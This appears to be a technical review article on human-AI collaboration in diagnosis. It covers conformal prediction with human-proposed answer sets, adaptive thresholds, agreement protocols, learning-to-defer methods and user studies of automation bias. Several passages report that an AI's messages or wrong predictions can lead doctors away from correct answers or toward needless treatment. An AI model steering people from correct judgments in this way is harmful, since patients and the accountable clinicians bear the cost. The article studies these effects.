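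### The correct answers most at risk

Even with a removal limit of 5%, the correct answers that the AI removes may be the ones for which the person's knowledge matters most, because it removes those to which the model assigns the lowest probability rather than removing at random.

Suppose 5% of the correct diagnoses on a doctor's lists depend on something she noticed at the bedside, and the model gives them low probabilities because it doesn't have this information. The AI could remove all of them and still stay within the limit. The remaining correct diagnoses would be ones the model might have found without her.

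The method allows a partial remedy because it can use more than two categories. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, notes that each category can have its own error level. A clinic could let doctors mark a diagnosis they suspect for reasons outside the record, and set a separate removal limit for marked diagnoses. A limit of 5% would require at least 19 past cases in which a marked diagnosis was correct, and a limit of 1% would require at least 99. The clinic could also set a stricter limit for melanoma than for a mole, since the basic method treats removing either one as equally bad.

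### From a good set to a good choice

Someone must still choose a diagnosis from the final set. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues studied what people do with such sets in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026). They asked 50 people to count shapes in 20 cluttered images each. Participants saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI given a very noisy copy of the image then returned its own set. Participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, and gave a final range after the AI responded again.

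The researchers ran three versions of the system with different limits. In one version, people whose first range contained the true number dropped that number in 5.1% of trials when the AI had kept it, and in 35.3% when the AI had dropped it. In another, people whose first range missed the true number added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it, and in 6.4% when the AI did not.

People's answers clearly correlate with the AI's sets, but about two thirds of people who had missed the true number still missed it after the AI supplied it. These differences may overstate the AI's influence, because it probably also made more errors on crowded images, where people were less sure of themselves. Comparing versions avoids most of this problem. People abandoned correct answers more often with the version that had a looser removal limit, though each version had only about 17 participants.

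The removal limit can still tell us something about harm in the sense of Straitouri and colleagues, where a person who would have been right alone ends up wrong with the system. Suppose that a doctor must choose from the final set, that her unaided diagnosis would have been on her own list, and that a final set containing the truth never leads her to abandon a correct diagnosis. Harm then requires the AI to remove the truth from her list, so its share of all cases is at most

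ε × P(Y ∈ H).

If the AI removes the true diagnosis from at most 5% of the lists that contain it, and 80% of lists contain it, then the AI removes the truth in at most 4% of all cases. The actual harm may be lower, because a doctor who listed both mole and melanoma might have picked the wrong one anyway. If she is allowed to choose a diagnosis outside the final set, she can also return to the one the AI removed.

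The last of the three assumptions is the weakest. Suppose a doctor lists only "mole", which is correct, and the AI adds "melanoma". By the removal rate, this is a success because the final set still contains the correct diagnosis. But if the addition persuades her to diagnose melanoma, the AI has led her from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one without removing anything. A higher recovery target makes such additions more common, and no limit on removals can prevent the harm they do.

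## What happens when people adapt to the AI over time?

A doctor who works with the same AI for months learns how it behaves. If it reliably adds common skin conditions to her lists, she may stop writing them down. If it always shortens long lists, she may add a few unlikely diagnoses, since she loses nothing by it. Noorani and colleagues call such changes "Human-to-AI Adaptation". They break exchangeability, because the clinic calibrated the AI on her old lists and now applies it to lists she writes differently.

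### How a sensible habit breaks the guarantee

Suppose the clinic uses the thresholds from the photograph example, so a diagnosis the doctor listed stays in the set if the model gives it at least 7%, while one the doctor didn't list needs 40%. The doctor's lists contain the right diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, 70 with common conditions and 10 with unusual ones. The AI keeps all 70 common diagnoses and drops four of the 10 unusual ones, so the removal rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. It also adds the right diagnosis for 14 of the other 20 patients.

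Then the doctor stops listing common conditions, while the patients and the model stay the same. Her lists now contain the right diagnosis for only 10 patients, and the AI still drops four of these, so the removal rate is 40%. To be included in the final sets, the 70 common diagnoses now have to meet a threshold of 40% instead of 7%, and perhaps 60 of them do. The recovery rate rises from 70% to 82%, but the final sets contain the right diagnosis for only 80 patients instead of 90.

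Copying the AI causes a different failure. If the doctor sees the model's ranking first and lists its two most likely diagnoses, no other diagnosis can have a probability above one third. That is below the 40% needed for the AI to add a diagnosis, so it adds none and the recovery rate is zero.

The clinic could collect new lists and recalibrate, but new thresholds change what the AI does, and the doctor may adapt again. The problem is worse when she and the AI go back and forth several times about one patient. The AI's first set influences her second list, so lists recorded under one threshold don't show what she would have written under another.

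### Adjusting the threshold after every case

The usual remedy comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, who had changing markets in mind rather than changing doctors. Instead of setting the threshold once, their method corrects it after each case. It keeps a working error rate α_t, uses it to choose the threshold for case t, and then applies the update

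α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it. A lower working error rate means a higher threshold and a longer set. With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. If the working error rate falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The working error rate therefore stays within a narrow range, which is possible only if the share of misses approaches the target over time. With these settings, that share is guaranteed to be within 2 percentage points of 10% after about 9,000 cases.

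Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. They examined 12 stocks and show results for four, chosen because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed rate failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage near 90%. The adaptive method also did well on the other stocks.

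Noorani and colleagues apply the same idea to the two thresholds for human-proposed sets. When the doctor listed the true diagnosis, only the threshold b for listed answers changes:

b_{t+1} = b_t + η(e_t − ε),

where η is the step size and e_t is 1 if the AI removed the truth and 0 if it kept it. When she missed the true diagnosis, only the threshold for unlisted answers changes, in the same way but with δ in place of ε.

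Suppose b is 0.93, the removal limit ε is 5% and the step is 0.05. A wrongly removed diagnosis raises b to 0.9775, which makes the AI less likely to remove a diagnosis. Each correct diagnosis it keeps lowers b by 0.0025.

After N₁ cases in which the person listed the truth, the removal rate differs from ε by at most

(1 + η × max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (η × N₁).

With 1,000 such cases, this is 1.0475/50, or about 0.02, so the removal rate must be between 2.9% and 7.1%. The guarantee holds however the doctor changes her lists. But it is weaker for the recovery rate, which depends only on the diagnoses she misses, because a good doctor misses few. If the 1,000 cases come from 1,250 patients, the recovery rate is based on the other 250. With a target of 70%, it is guaranteed only to be between about 62% and 78%.

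A larger step gives a tighter bound but makes the threshold less stable, as the table shows for a removal limit of 5%.

| Step | Rise after a removal | Fall after a kept diagnosis | Largest possible gap after 1,000 relevant cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00475 | 0.00025 | 20.1 points |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.3 points |

The step that gives the best bound is not the best one for the doctor. With a step of 0.5, one removal would raise the threshold from 0.93 to about 1.4. The AI would then keep everything the doctor listed, however implausible, until she had listed the truth 17 more times.

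In tests, Noorani and colleagues switched the human-proposed sets partway from two labels to three, ordered photographs from more to less distorted, and ordered patients from young to old. Adjusting the thresholds kept both error rates close to their targets, while the rates drifted away when the thresholds were fixed. But the fixed thresholds were calibrated on one-label sets, the least distorted photographs or patients aged 30 or younger, so they were bound to fit the later cases badly. Recalibrating every month would be a stronger comparison. The researchers also scheduled the switch to three labels, so these tests did not include a person reacting to the AI.

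### When does the clinic learn the truth?

The update needs the true answer after every case. For stock prices the answer arrives the next day, but a biopsy result takes longer and many patients never have a biopsy. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the guarantees of online methods depend on timely feedback, and that tracking each case until its outcome is known can take substantial resources. It therefore makes choosing which cases to track, and for how long, part of the design.

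*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) offers a simple solution when the correct answer to each case always arrives within n cases, which is to run n copies of an algorithm in rotation. With ten copies, the first handles cases 1, 11, 21 and so on, and each copy receives the result of its last case before its next one. But each copy learns from only a tenth of the cases. If we run ten copies of the two-threshold method this way, the bound after 1,000 relevant cases widens from 2 to 21 percentage points.

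Missing answers are harder to handle than late ones, especially when the AI influences which answers go missing. Suppose the AI removes melanoma from the doctor's list and she therefore orders no biopsy. If the clinic records this as a success, the threshold falls and the AI removes melanoma more readily from the next list. If the clinic instead leaves out unresolved cases, it learns mostly from patients for whom someone still suspected the right disease. It could avoid both problems by following up a random sample of patients, whatever the final set contained.

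Researchers are working on methods that need less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) gives conditions under which a learner with only partial feedback still reaches the target coverage in the long run.

### What a long-run average allows

A method can meet a long-run coverage target without being useful. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a trivial method that ignores the data and achieves exactly 90% coverage by giving the largest possible set 90% of the time and the smallest possible set otherwise. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that even if average coverage converges over the long run, this does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

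For the clinic, this means errors can cluster. With a step of 0.05 and a removal limit of 5%, the argument behind the bound allows as many as 23 removals in 50 consecutive relevant cases. This could happen if the doctor began to list correct diagnoses that the model considered very unlikely just after the threshold had fallen. The removals could also all affect melanoma patients. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) raises the open question of how to keep sets informative while the data drift, without giving up the long-run guarantee.

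The bound is also two-sided, so the removal rate cannot stay far below its limit. Suppose the doctor and the model agree so well that her correct diagnoses never score above 0.50. The threshold starts at 0.93 and falls by 0.0025 each time the AI keeps a correct diagnosis. After about 170 correct diagnoses, the threshold drops below 0.50 and the AI begins to remove some. In the long run, the AI removes 5% of her correct diagnoses, however good the model is.

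A lower threshold also removes more wrong diagnoses, which makes the sets shorter. But a clinic may see 5% as a maximum rather than a target. It could then keep the threshold from falling below some value, such as 0.90. The proof of the upper limit still works, because a floor can only make the AI keep more of what the doctor listed. The removal rate could then stay well below 5%, but the sets would be longer.

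### Several rounds about one patient

In February 2026, Noorani and colleagues extended the framework to conversations. In each round, the person proposes a set of answers and writes a message, and the AI replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop. The correct answer is then revealed, and the system updates its two thresholds before the next case. The thresholds stay fixed during a conversation, but the AI's sets can still change because each new message may change the probabilities.

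With several rounds, a wrongly removed answer can be defined in more than one way, so the user supplies a rule for when the AI's set must contain the truth. The rule might apply whenever the person's current set contains the truth, only when her last two sets did, or whenever she has listed it at any point so far. A case counts as an error if the AI's set omits the truth in any round where the rule applies. A second rule covers recovery, and in the experiments it applied in the last round if the person's set lacked the truth. Because the last round can't be identified in advance, the AI applies this second rule as if every round were the last.

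The same error can be classified differently depending on whether the rule considers only the person's current list or everything she has ever listed. Suppose a doctor lists Lyme disease, which is correct, and ringworm. The AI keeps both, but its message includes arguments for ringworm. She drops Lyme disease from her next list, and the AI's next set omits it too. Under the rule about her current list, this is at most a failed recovery, because the AI kept Lyme disease while she listed it. The rule about everything she ever listed counts it as a wrongful removal.

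In a summary for general readers, Noorani and colleagues warn that an AI can talk a person out of a correct answer. But their method limits only which answers the AI leaves out of its set, not what its messages say.

Let E_t be 1 if case t has a removal error and 0 otherwise. After each case, the threshold for removals rises by η(1 − ε) if there was an error and falls by ηε if there was not, but never below zero. If it starts at zero, then after any number of cases T,

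(1/T) × (E₁ + … + E_T) ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT).

The same holds for failed recoveries, with δ in place of ε. With a step of 0.05 and 1,000 cases, the excess over the limit is at most 2.1 percentage points. The theorem requires only a mild technical condition on the rules, and no assumptions about the person, the patients or the quality of the AI.

### An average over the wrong cases

The new guarantee is almost the same as the single-round one, except that it divides the errors by all cases, T, instead of only those in which the person listed the truth. With a limit of 5%, the AI may wrongly remove the truth for 50 of 1,000 patients. If the doctor listed the truth for 800 of the 1,000, the AI may remove it in 6.25% of those cases. If she listed it for 200, the rate rises to 25%, and if she listed it for only 50, the AI may remove it every time.

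The effect on recovery is more serious because it is greatest for good doctors. Suppose the clinic sets δ = 30%, intending the AI to find at least 70% of the diagnoses the doctor misses. Counted over all 1,000 patients, this allows 300 failures. If the doctor misses only 200 diagnoses, the AI stays within the limit even if it recovers none of them.

The update rule would lead to this result. With a step of 0.05, the recovery threshold rises by 0.035 after a failure and falls by 0.015 after any other case. If the doctor missed the diagnosis for one in five patients and the AI failed on all of them, the rises would average 0.007 per patient and the falls 0.012. The threshold would stay close to zero, so the AI would add only diagnoses that the model rated as almost certain.

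The graphs do not resolve this because, according to their captions, they also divide the errors by the total number of trials so far. A curve that settles at 5% therefore doesn't show what share of people's correct answers the AI removed.

The problem seems easy to fix by updating each threshold only after cases in which its rule applied, as the single-round version does. The same proof would then limit the error rate among those cases, but the guarantee would take longer to become useful because the number of those cases would replace T.

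### Do the limits change what people decide?

Noorani and colleagues first tested the method with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing the doctor. It saw an artificial patient's age, sex and first symptoms and kept a list of two diagnoses. DeepSeek-Chat played the AI and had other clinical evidence. The two could talk for up to six rounds. The simulated doctor abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the removal limit was looser, and found more of the correct diagnoses it had missed at first when the recovery target was stricter.

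The instructions to the simulated doctor made this result likely. They said that the AI had findings the doctor could not see, and that the doctor should not "stubbornly repeat" its previous answer. A model that follows them will move toward the AI's set. Real doctors may be more stubborn, or may become so after the AI has misled them.

The second test was the shape-counting study described earlier. Its 50 participants did the task one after another, and the researchers assigned each to one of three versions of the AI. Everyone with the same version shared one pair of thresholds, so the system had to adjust to each new person.

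| Version | Limit on wrongful removals | Limit on failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

The limits on failed recoveries were very loose. If these errors settled at their targets, measured as shares of all trials, then in at least half of the trials neither the person's last proposal nor the AI's reply contained the true number. The study therefore tested whether changing the limits changes people's answers, and the AI was not meant to be as helpful as possible.

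With version A, people whose first range contained the true number dropped that number in 28.6% of trials when the AI's set omitted it, compared with 5.8% when the set included it. Noorani and colleagues conclude that such omissions can lead people to discard correct answers. But the AI's errors were not randomly assigned, and images that are hard for the AI are probably hard for people too.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people make 100 correct first guesses, 80 on easy images and 20 on crowded ones, and abandon 3% of those on easy images and 40% of those on crowded ones, whatever the AI shows them. If the AI omits the true number for 5% of the easy images and half of the crowded ones, people will abandon 29% of their correct guesses when it omits the number and 7% when it doesn't. These figures are close to the observed ones, even though the AI has no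 influence on people in the example.

The comparison between versions is more reliable because the people assigned to each version saw the same kind of images. Versions A and B differ only in the limit on removals, and comparing them gave the earlier finding that people abandon more correct guesses under a looser limit. Versions A and C differ only in the limit on failed recoveries, and people with A, which had the stricter limit, found more of the numbers they had missed. Both results suggest that the limits affect people's answers as well as the AI's sets.

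The paper shows these two comparisons only as graphs. The researchers assigned people to versions in rotation as they arrived, and each version had so few people that some unusually stubborn or trusting participants could account for part of a difference. The study also had no group without an AI, and people saw each image again before revising their range, which could have improved their answers even without the AI's set.

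After each trial, participants saw the true number and could judge how reliable the AI had been. They may have changed how they used it over their 20 trials, which is the kind of adaptation the method is supposed to handle. But the results combine all trials, so they don't show whether people began to ignore an AI that had misled them.

### Talking until both agree

An older approach treats the person and the AI as equals who exchange beliefs until they agree. It builds on a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 about two people who start with the same correct probabilities, receive different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If each knows the other's resulting probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. Later work showed how the two people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current probabilities.

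In the earlier example of emergency patients, the model gives everyone a 30% risk of infection. The doctor replies with 90% if she sees a stiff neck and 15% if she doesn't. Once the model has learned that 90% of the patients for whom she says 90% are infected, it can adopt her figure without any information about the stiff neck.

Real doctors do not apply Bayes' rule perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption that they do with a weaker one, conversation calibration. It requires each side's replies to be calibrated given what the other side just said. For example, when the doctor says 90% and the AI replies 60%, 60% of those patients should have the infection.

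Conversation calibration ensures that disagreement is productive. If q is one side's prediction, p is the other side's reply and Y is the outcome, then

average of (q − Y)² − average of (p − Y)² = average of (p − q)².

When a reply differs from the previous prediction, the average squared error therefore falls by the average squared difference between the two. For the emergency patients, the error falls from 0.21 to 0.12, and this decrease of 0.09 equals the average squared difference between the model's 30% prediction and the doctor's replies.

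The squared error can fall by at most 1 in total, so large disagreements can't continue forever. Collina and colleagues prove that after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the two sides come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases. Here, ε and δ are tolerances for disagreement, not the limits on removal and recovery. If both are 0.1, this takes at most 1,000 rounds.

This is a worst case, and most conversations should be much shorter. But no doctor would want to state a probability for each of 49 diseases in every round, and doing so makes the maximum 49 times as large. Collina and colleagues therefore also let both sides name only the action they would take, such as prescribing antibiotics. The conversation continues until each side rates the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The maximum is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, regardless of the number of diseases.

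A person and an AI can agree without combining everything they know. Suppose there are only two blood types, equally common, and the doctor knows the patient's type while the AI knows the donor's. Each will put the chance of a match at 50%, so they agree at once, even though together they know whether the types match. Collina and colleagues cite work on when agreement does reflect all the information both sides have.

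### What each approach assumes about the person

Collina and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that makes any model's replies conversation-calibrated, so any model can take part in such a conversation. They have no such algorithm for the doctor. An ideal Bayesian with correct starting probabilities would meet the condition, but a real doctor might not. In Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles, an explanation from the AI raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy. This kind of change can destroy calibration in later rounds.

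Noorani and colleagues make no assumption about how the person thinks. The person may be overconfident, change strategy or ignore the AI, and only has to provide a set of answers, without probabilities. They also object to treating the person and the AI as equals, because the person is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI at all. Because they assume so little, their conclusion is weaker. Their theorem limits errors in the AI's sets, while the agreement theorem guarantees that both sides end up with more accurate predictions. Both approaches work only if the correct answer is known after each case.

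The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final prediction will be more accurate than the one the person would have made alone. In the protocol, the AI gives its prediction first, so the person's "initial" prediction is the one she makes after seeing the AI's. The theorem compares the final prediction only with that one and with the AI's own. An ideal Bayesian loses nothing by seeing the AI's prediction first, but a real doctor might if it drew her away from a better judgment.

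If the AI's predictions are calibrated, a doctor who repeats them satisfies the theorem's condition, because her copies are calibrated too. She and the AI agree immediately, but their estimate leaves out what she knows about the stiff neck. A clinic could detect this by asking for her estimate before showing her the AI's.

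## Can calibrated uncertainty settle who should decide each case?

A hospital that reads thousands of scans a week cannot have a doctor discuss each one with an AI. It could instead use deferral, letting the AI decide some cases alone and sending the rest to a doctor. The choice between them matters a great deal because only one then judges each case.

A model's calibrated confidence alone can't settle who should decide each case, because the choice also depends on how likely the doctor is to be right. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about a patient with a rash and a 90% chance with a mole, while the doctor's chances are 60% and 97%. A rule that defers to the doctor whenever the model's confidence is below 80% gives the rash to the doctor and the mole to the model, which is the less accurate choice both times. If the two complaints are equally common, accuracy is 75%, worse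 than leaving everything to the doctor (78.5%) or to the model (80%). Comparing the two chances for each patient gives the rash to the model and the mole to the doctor, which raises accuracy to 83.5%.

Even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated in this example, the hospital also needs to know how reliable the doctor is on each kind of case.

### A rule that compares two chances

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when all errors are equally bad. If M is the expert's answer, the system should defer when

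P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X = x).

The left side is how often the expert is right about cases that look like x to the model. The right side is the chance that the model's best answer is right. If asking the expert carries a penalty, we subtract it from the left side, using a scale where an error has a penalty of 1.

This rule can make use of private information without access to it. In the earlier example of 100 emergency patients, the doctor is right 86% of the time and the model 70%, so the rule sends all 100 to her. Because the rule cannot pick out the 20 with a stiff neck, deferral saves her no time.

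In practice, both sides of the rule have to be learned from past cases. One approach is to train the model to be as accurate as possible, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their outputs. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail, using an example with two groups of cases. The expert is always right about the larger group. The model can only separate the two possible answers with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups, so a model trained on all the cases fits neither group well. If the model is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the expert and the line only has to fit the smaller one.

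Their method treats deferral as one more possible answer. A network for seven diagnoses gets eight outputs, and softmax turns these into shares. For a past case with true answer y, the training loss is

−log q(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer),

where q is the share of an output. The network lowers this loss by giving a large share to the true answer and, where the expert was right, to deferral. It defers when q(defer) is at least as large as every other share. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss leads to the rule above.

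### Is the most accurate model the best teammate?

The example with two groups suggests that a less accurate model can be the better partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, make this argument for a setting where the person sees the model's answer and confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the task herself. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. If she is right with probability a when she solves it, she should accept whenever the model's confidence is at least

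a − λ/(1 + β).

With a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the cutoff is 75%. Below it she ignores the model, so its errors there do no harm. More errors below the cutoff are acceptable if the model becomes reliable above it in exchange.

The most accurate model does not always give a human-AI team the highest expected payoff. Bansal and colleagues trained models directly for that payoff. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, the team's average payoff with a simple model rose from 0.593 to 0.654, although the model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%.

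The results on real data are less encouraging. On four datasets about loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital, retraining lowered the payoff the team earned with both types of model that Bansal and colleagues tried. On one of the loan datasets and on reoffending, the payoff fell to 0.50, the same as a person earns by solving every task herself. The retrained models had apparently become too unsure to be useful. Part of the problem is that the training measure gives only 0.6 for a correct answer at 80% confidence, whereas the team earns 1. Bansal and colleagues also assumed a perfectly accurate person who follows the cutoff exactly, and no real people took part.

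### When an expert seems 150% reliable

Mozannar and Sontag's loss can produce good deferral decisions but bad estimates of the expert's reliability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trace this to how the shares relate to probabilities. If the expert is right with probability p, the ideal share for deferral is p/(1 + p), so even a perfect expert should get a share of only one half. To recover p from a share q, we compute q/(1 − q). Training does not rule out a share of 0.6, which would give the expert a 150% chance of being right.

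Verma and Nalisnick used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate of the expert's reliability was above 100% for 39.4% of the 10,000 test photographs. Even after they capped these estimates at 100%, the average gap between estimated and actual reliability was 7.58 percentage points.

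They fix this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each answer and another for whether the expert is right. A logistic function keeps each output between 0 and 1. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, and accuracy was similar or better on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. However, the outputs for the different answers no longer form one set of probabilities, so only the figure for the most likely answer is usable. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) later showed in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the problem came from the symmetric form of the loss rather than from softmax itself, and that an asymmetric version of softmax also gives valid estimates.

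When doctors' time is limited, a hospital needs good estimates of how much deferring each case to a doctor would help, not just whether it would. Suppose a doctor has time for only one of two patients. For the first patient, she has a 97% chance of being right and the model has a 90% chance. For the second, her chance is 70% and the model's is 50%. Deferral would help both patients, but it would raise the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points for the second and only 7 for the first.

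But calibration is not enough, as with the model that gave every patient the clinic's overall melanoma rate. The doctor in the opening example is right 78.5% of the time overall, so a system that gives the doctor a 78.5% chance of being right for every patient is calibrated. That is higher than the model's 70% for the rash and lower than its 90% for the mole, so the system sends the rash to the doctor and the mole to the model, the same two mistakes as the crude rule.

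### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the system must decide whether to defer and to whom. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends both kinds of loss, the softmax and the one with separate yes-or-no outputs, to this case. In the softmax version, the estimate for each expert depends on the estimates for all the others. In one simulation, the error in its estimate for an expert who guessed at random grew as three other experts got better, but this did not happen with separate yes-or-no outputs.

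They also use conformal prediction to build a set of experts instead of a set of answers. The set should contain the best expert for the case at a chosen rate, and its members vote. In a test with ten simulated experts, a fixed panel of the five highest-ranked experts was right less than 80% of the time when only one or two experts knew the answer, because the others outvoted them. Conformal sets were right about 90% of the time. With three or more knowledgeable experts, the two methods did equally well. The first nonconformity score they tried included far too many experts, so these results rely on a modified version. Coverage here only concerns whether the set includes the best expert, so the vote can still give the wrong answer.

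In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) assign cases without training a deferral rule. If the model's conformal set contains a single answer, the system accepts it. If the set contains several, the system picks the expert who was right most often in past cases where both the expert's answer and the true answer were among those answers. For {melanoma, mole}, this would be the doctor who is best at telling melanomas from moles, even if another doctor is better overall.

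The table compares this method with the best trained method in their tests, using the same type of neural network.

| | Everyday photographs: accuracy | Sent to people | Labels per expert | Skin lesions: accuracy | Sent to people | Labels per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | – | 81.2% | 0% | – |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | – | 80.6% | 100% | – |
| Trained deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 | 89.2% | 15% | 8,000 |
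| Conformal deferral | 99.2% | 49% | 1,500 | 89.6% | 39% | 840 |

The main advantage is needing fewer labels. On the everyday photographs, Bary and colleagues estimate that the trained method needs at least 11,400 labels from each expert before it reliably does better. Few doctors have diagnosed that many cases with known answers. However, the experts were largely simulated. The everyday photographs come with labels from 2,571 real people, but each had labeled only 200, so the researchers generated more based on those people's recorded patterns of mistakes. The skin experts were entirely simulated.

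The method also brings back part of the problem from the opening example. It decides whether to defer based on the size of the model's prediction set, and uses the experts' records only to choose the expert and tune the error rate. A mole that the model is fairly sure about would stay with the model even if a doctor were better at moles. This did little harm on the everyday photographs, where the best error rate was below 1% and about half the photographs went to people anyway.

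### Records of real experts

According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, which describes a system from Google Research, deferral in medicine requires past images that the model did not see in training, each with a record of the model's prediction, the clinicians' diagnosis and the true disease. Screening programs that already employ human readers have many such records.

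*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) used records of this kind for CoDoC, a system that chooses between a model's opinion and the clinicians'. Compared with British breast cancer screening, in which two people read each mammogram and a third can settle disagreements, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% while missing no more cancers. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The researchers used existing, de-identified mammograms, so no doctor received a case that the system had deferred. The result therefore assumes that doctors would read deferred cases the same way they had read them before.

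Calibrated estimates might not settle who should decide each case, because people's reliability changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral rule that used one fixed estimate of their reliability would send them too many cases in the late morning and perhaps too few in the early morning.

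Mou and colleagues designed a deferral rule that takes into account how the expert has done so far. They tested it by replaying, in the original order, the 200 answers that each of three people had given when labeling CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. But the researchers had trained the system on how each person's accuracy changed over the session, which they had estimated from those same answers. The test shows that knowing someone's pattern of fatigue helps, but not whether the system could anticipate it on another day.

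Most of the gain came from this learned schedule. In simulations, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system gets feedback only on cases it has deferred, so once it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to test whether she has.

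Choosing who should decide each case is harder when experts are scarce. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can pass questions to a limited number of human experts. Deferring a question has a greater downside when the experts are busy, because it takes up time that other questions need. The system also learns whether deferral was worthwhile only after the expert has finished, and only for the questions it passed on.

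### What happens to the person who gets the hard cases?

Even a rested doctor may do worse on deferred cases than expected from her records, since the cases are harder and she knows the AI has declined to decide. Two experiments tested how people respond when an AI defers to them.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of saying whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. In existing records, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to 99.4%, so deferral could have improved on either alone. The researchers' rule deferred about 1% of photographs.

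They then chose 80 deferred photographs, exactly half of which the model got right, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. People told nothing about the AI were right 58.4% of the time. Telling people that the AI had deferred raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy, mainly by misleading people when the prediction was wrong.

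People also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. If a doctor and a model tended to make mistakes on the same cases, a hospital that estimated the doctor's reliability from all her cases would seriously overestimate her accuracy on the ones the model gets wrong.

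Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect in a preregistered study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians received written descriptions and X-rays of patients who had trouble breathing because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They chose treatments for three patients without AI and then for six more with it. For half of the clinicians, the system hid the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives the results for these predictions.

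| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the AI from leading clinicians to give needless treatment, but they missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. This increase was statistically significant, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. They may still have read it as a "no", or paid more attention to the diseases for which the AI did show a prediction. The second explanation would fit the different result in the Serengeti study, where the AI deferred on the whole photograph.

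Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools might therefore solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Until someone tests this, a hospital should estimate its doctors' reliability from cases the system has deferred to them, and should count missed and needless treatments separately.

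### Deferral or combination?

Deferral discards one of the two judgments in every case. This is harmful when the person and the AI have different evidence. In the earlier example of a rare disease, neither the doctor's sign nor the AI's was enough alone to justify treatment, so no deferral rule can help, but combining the two signs would.

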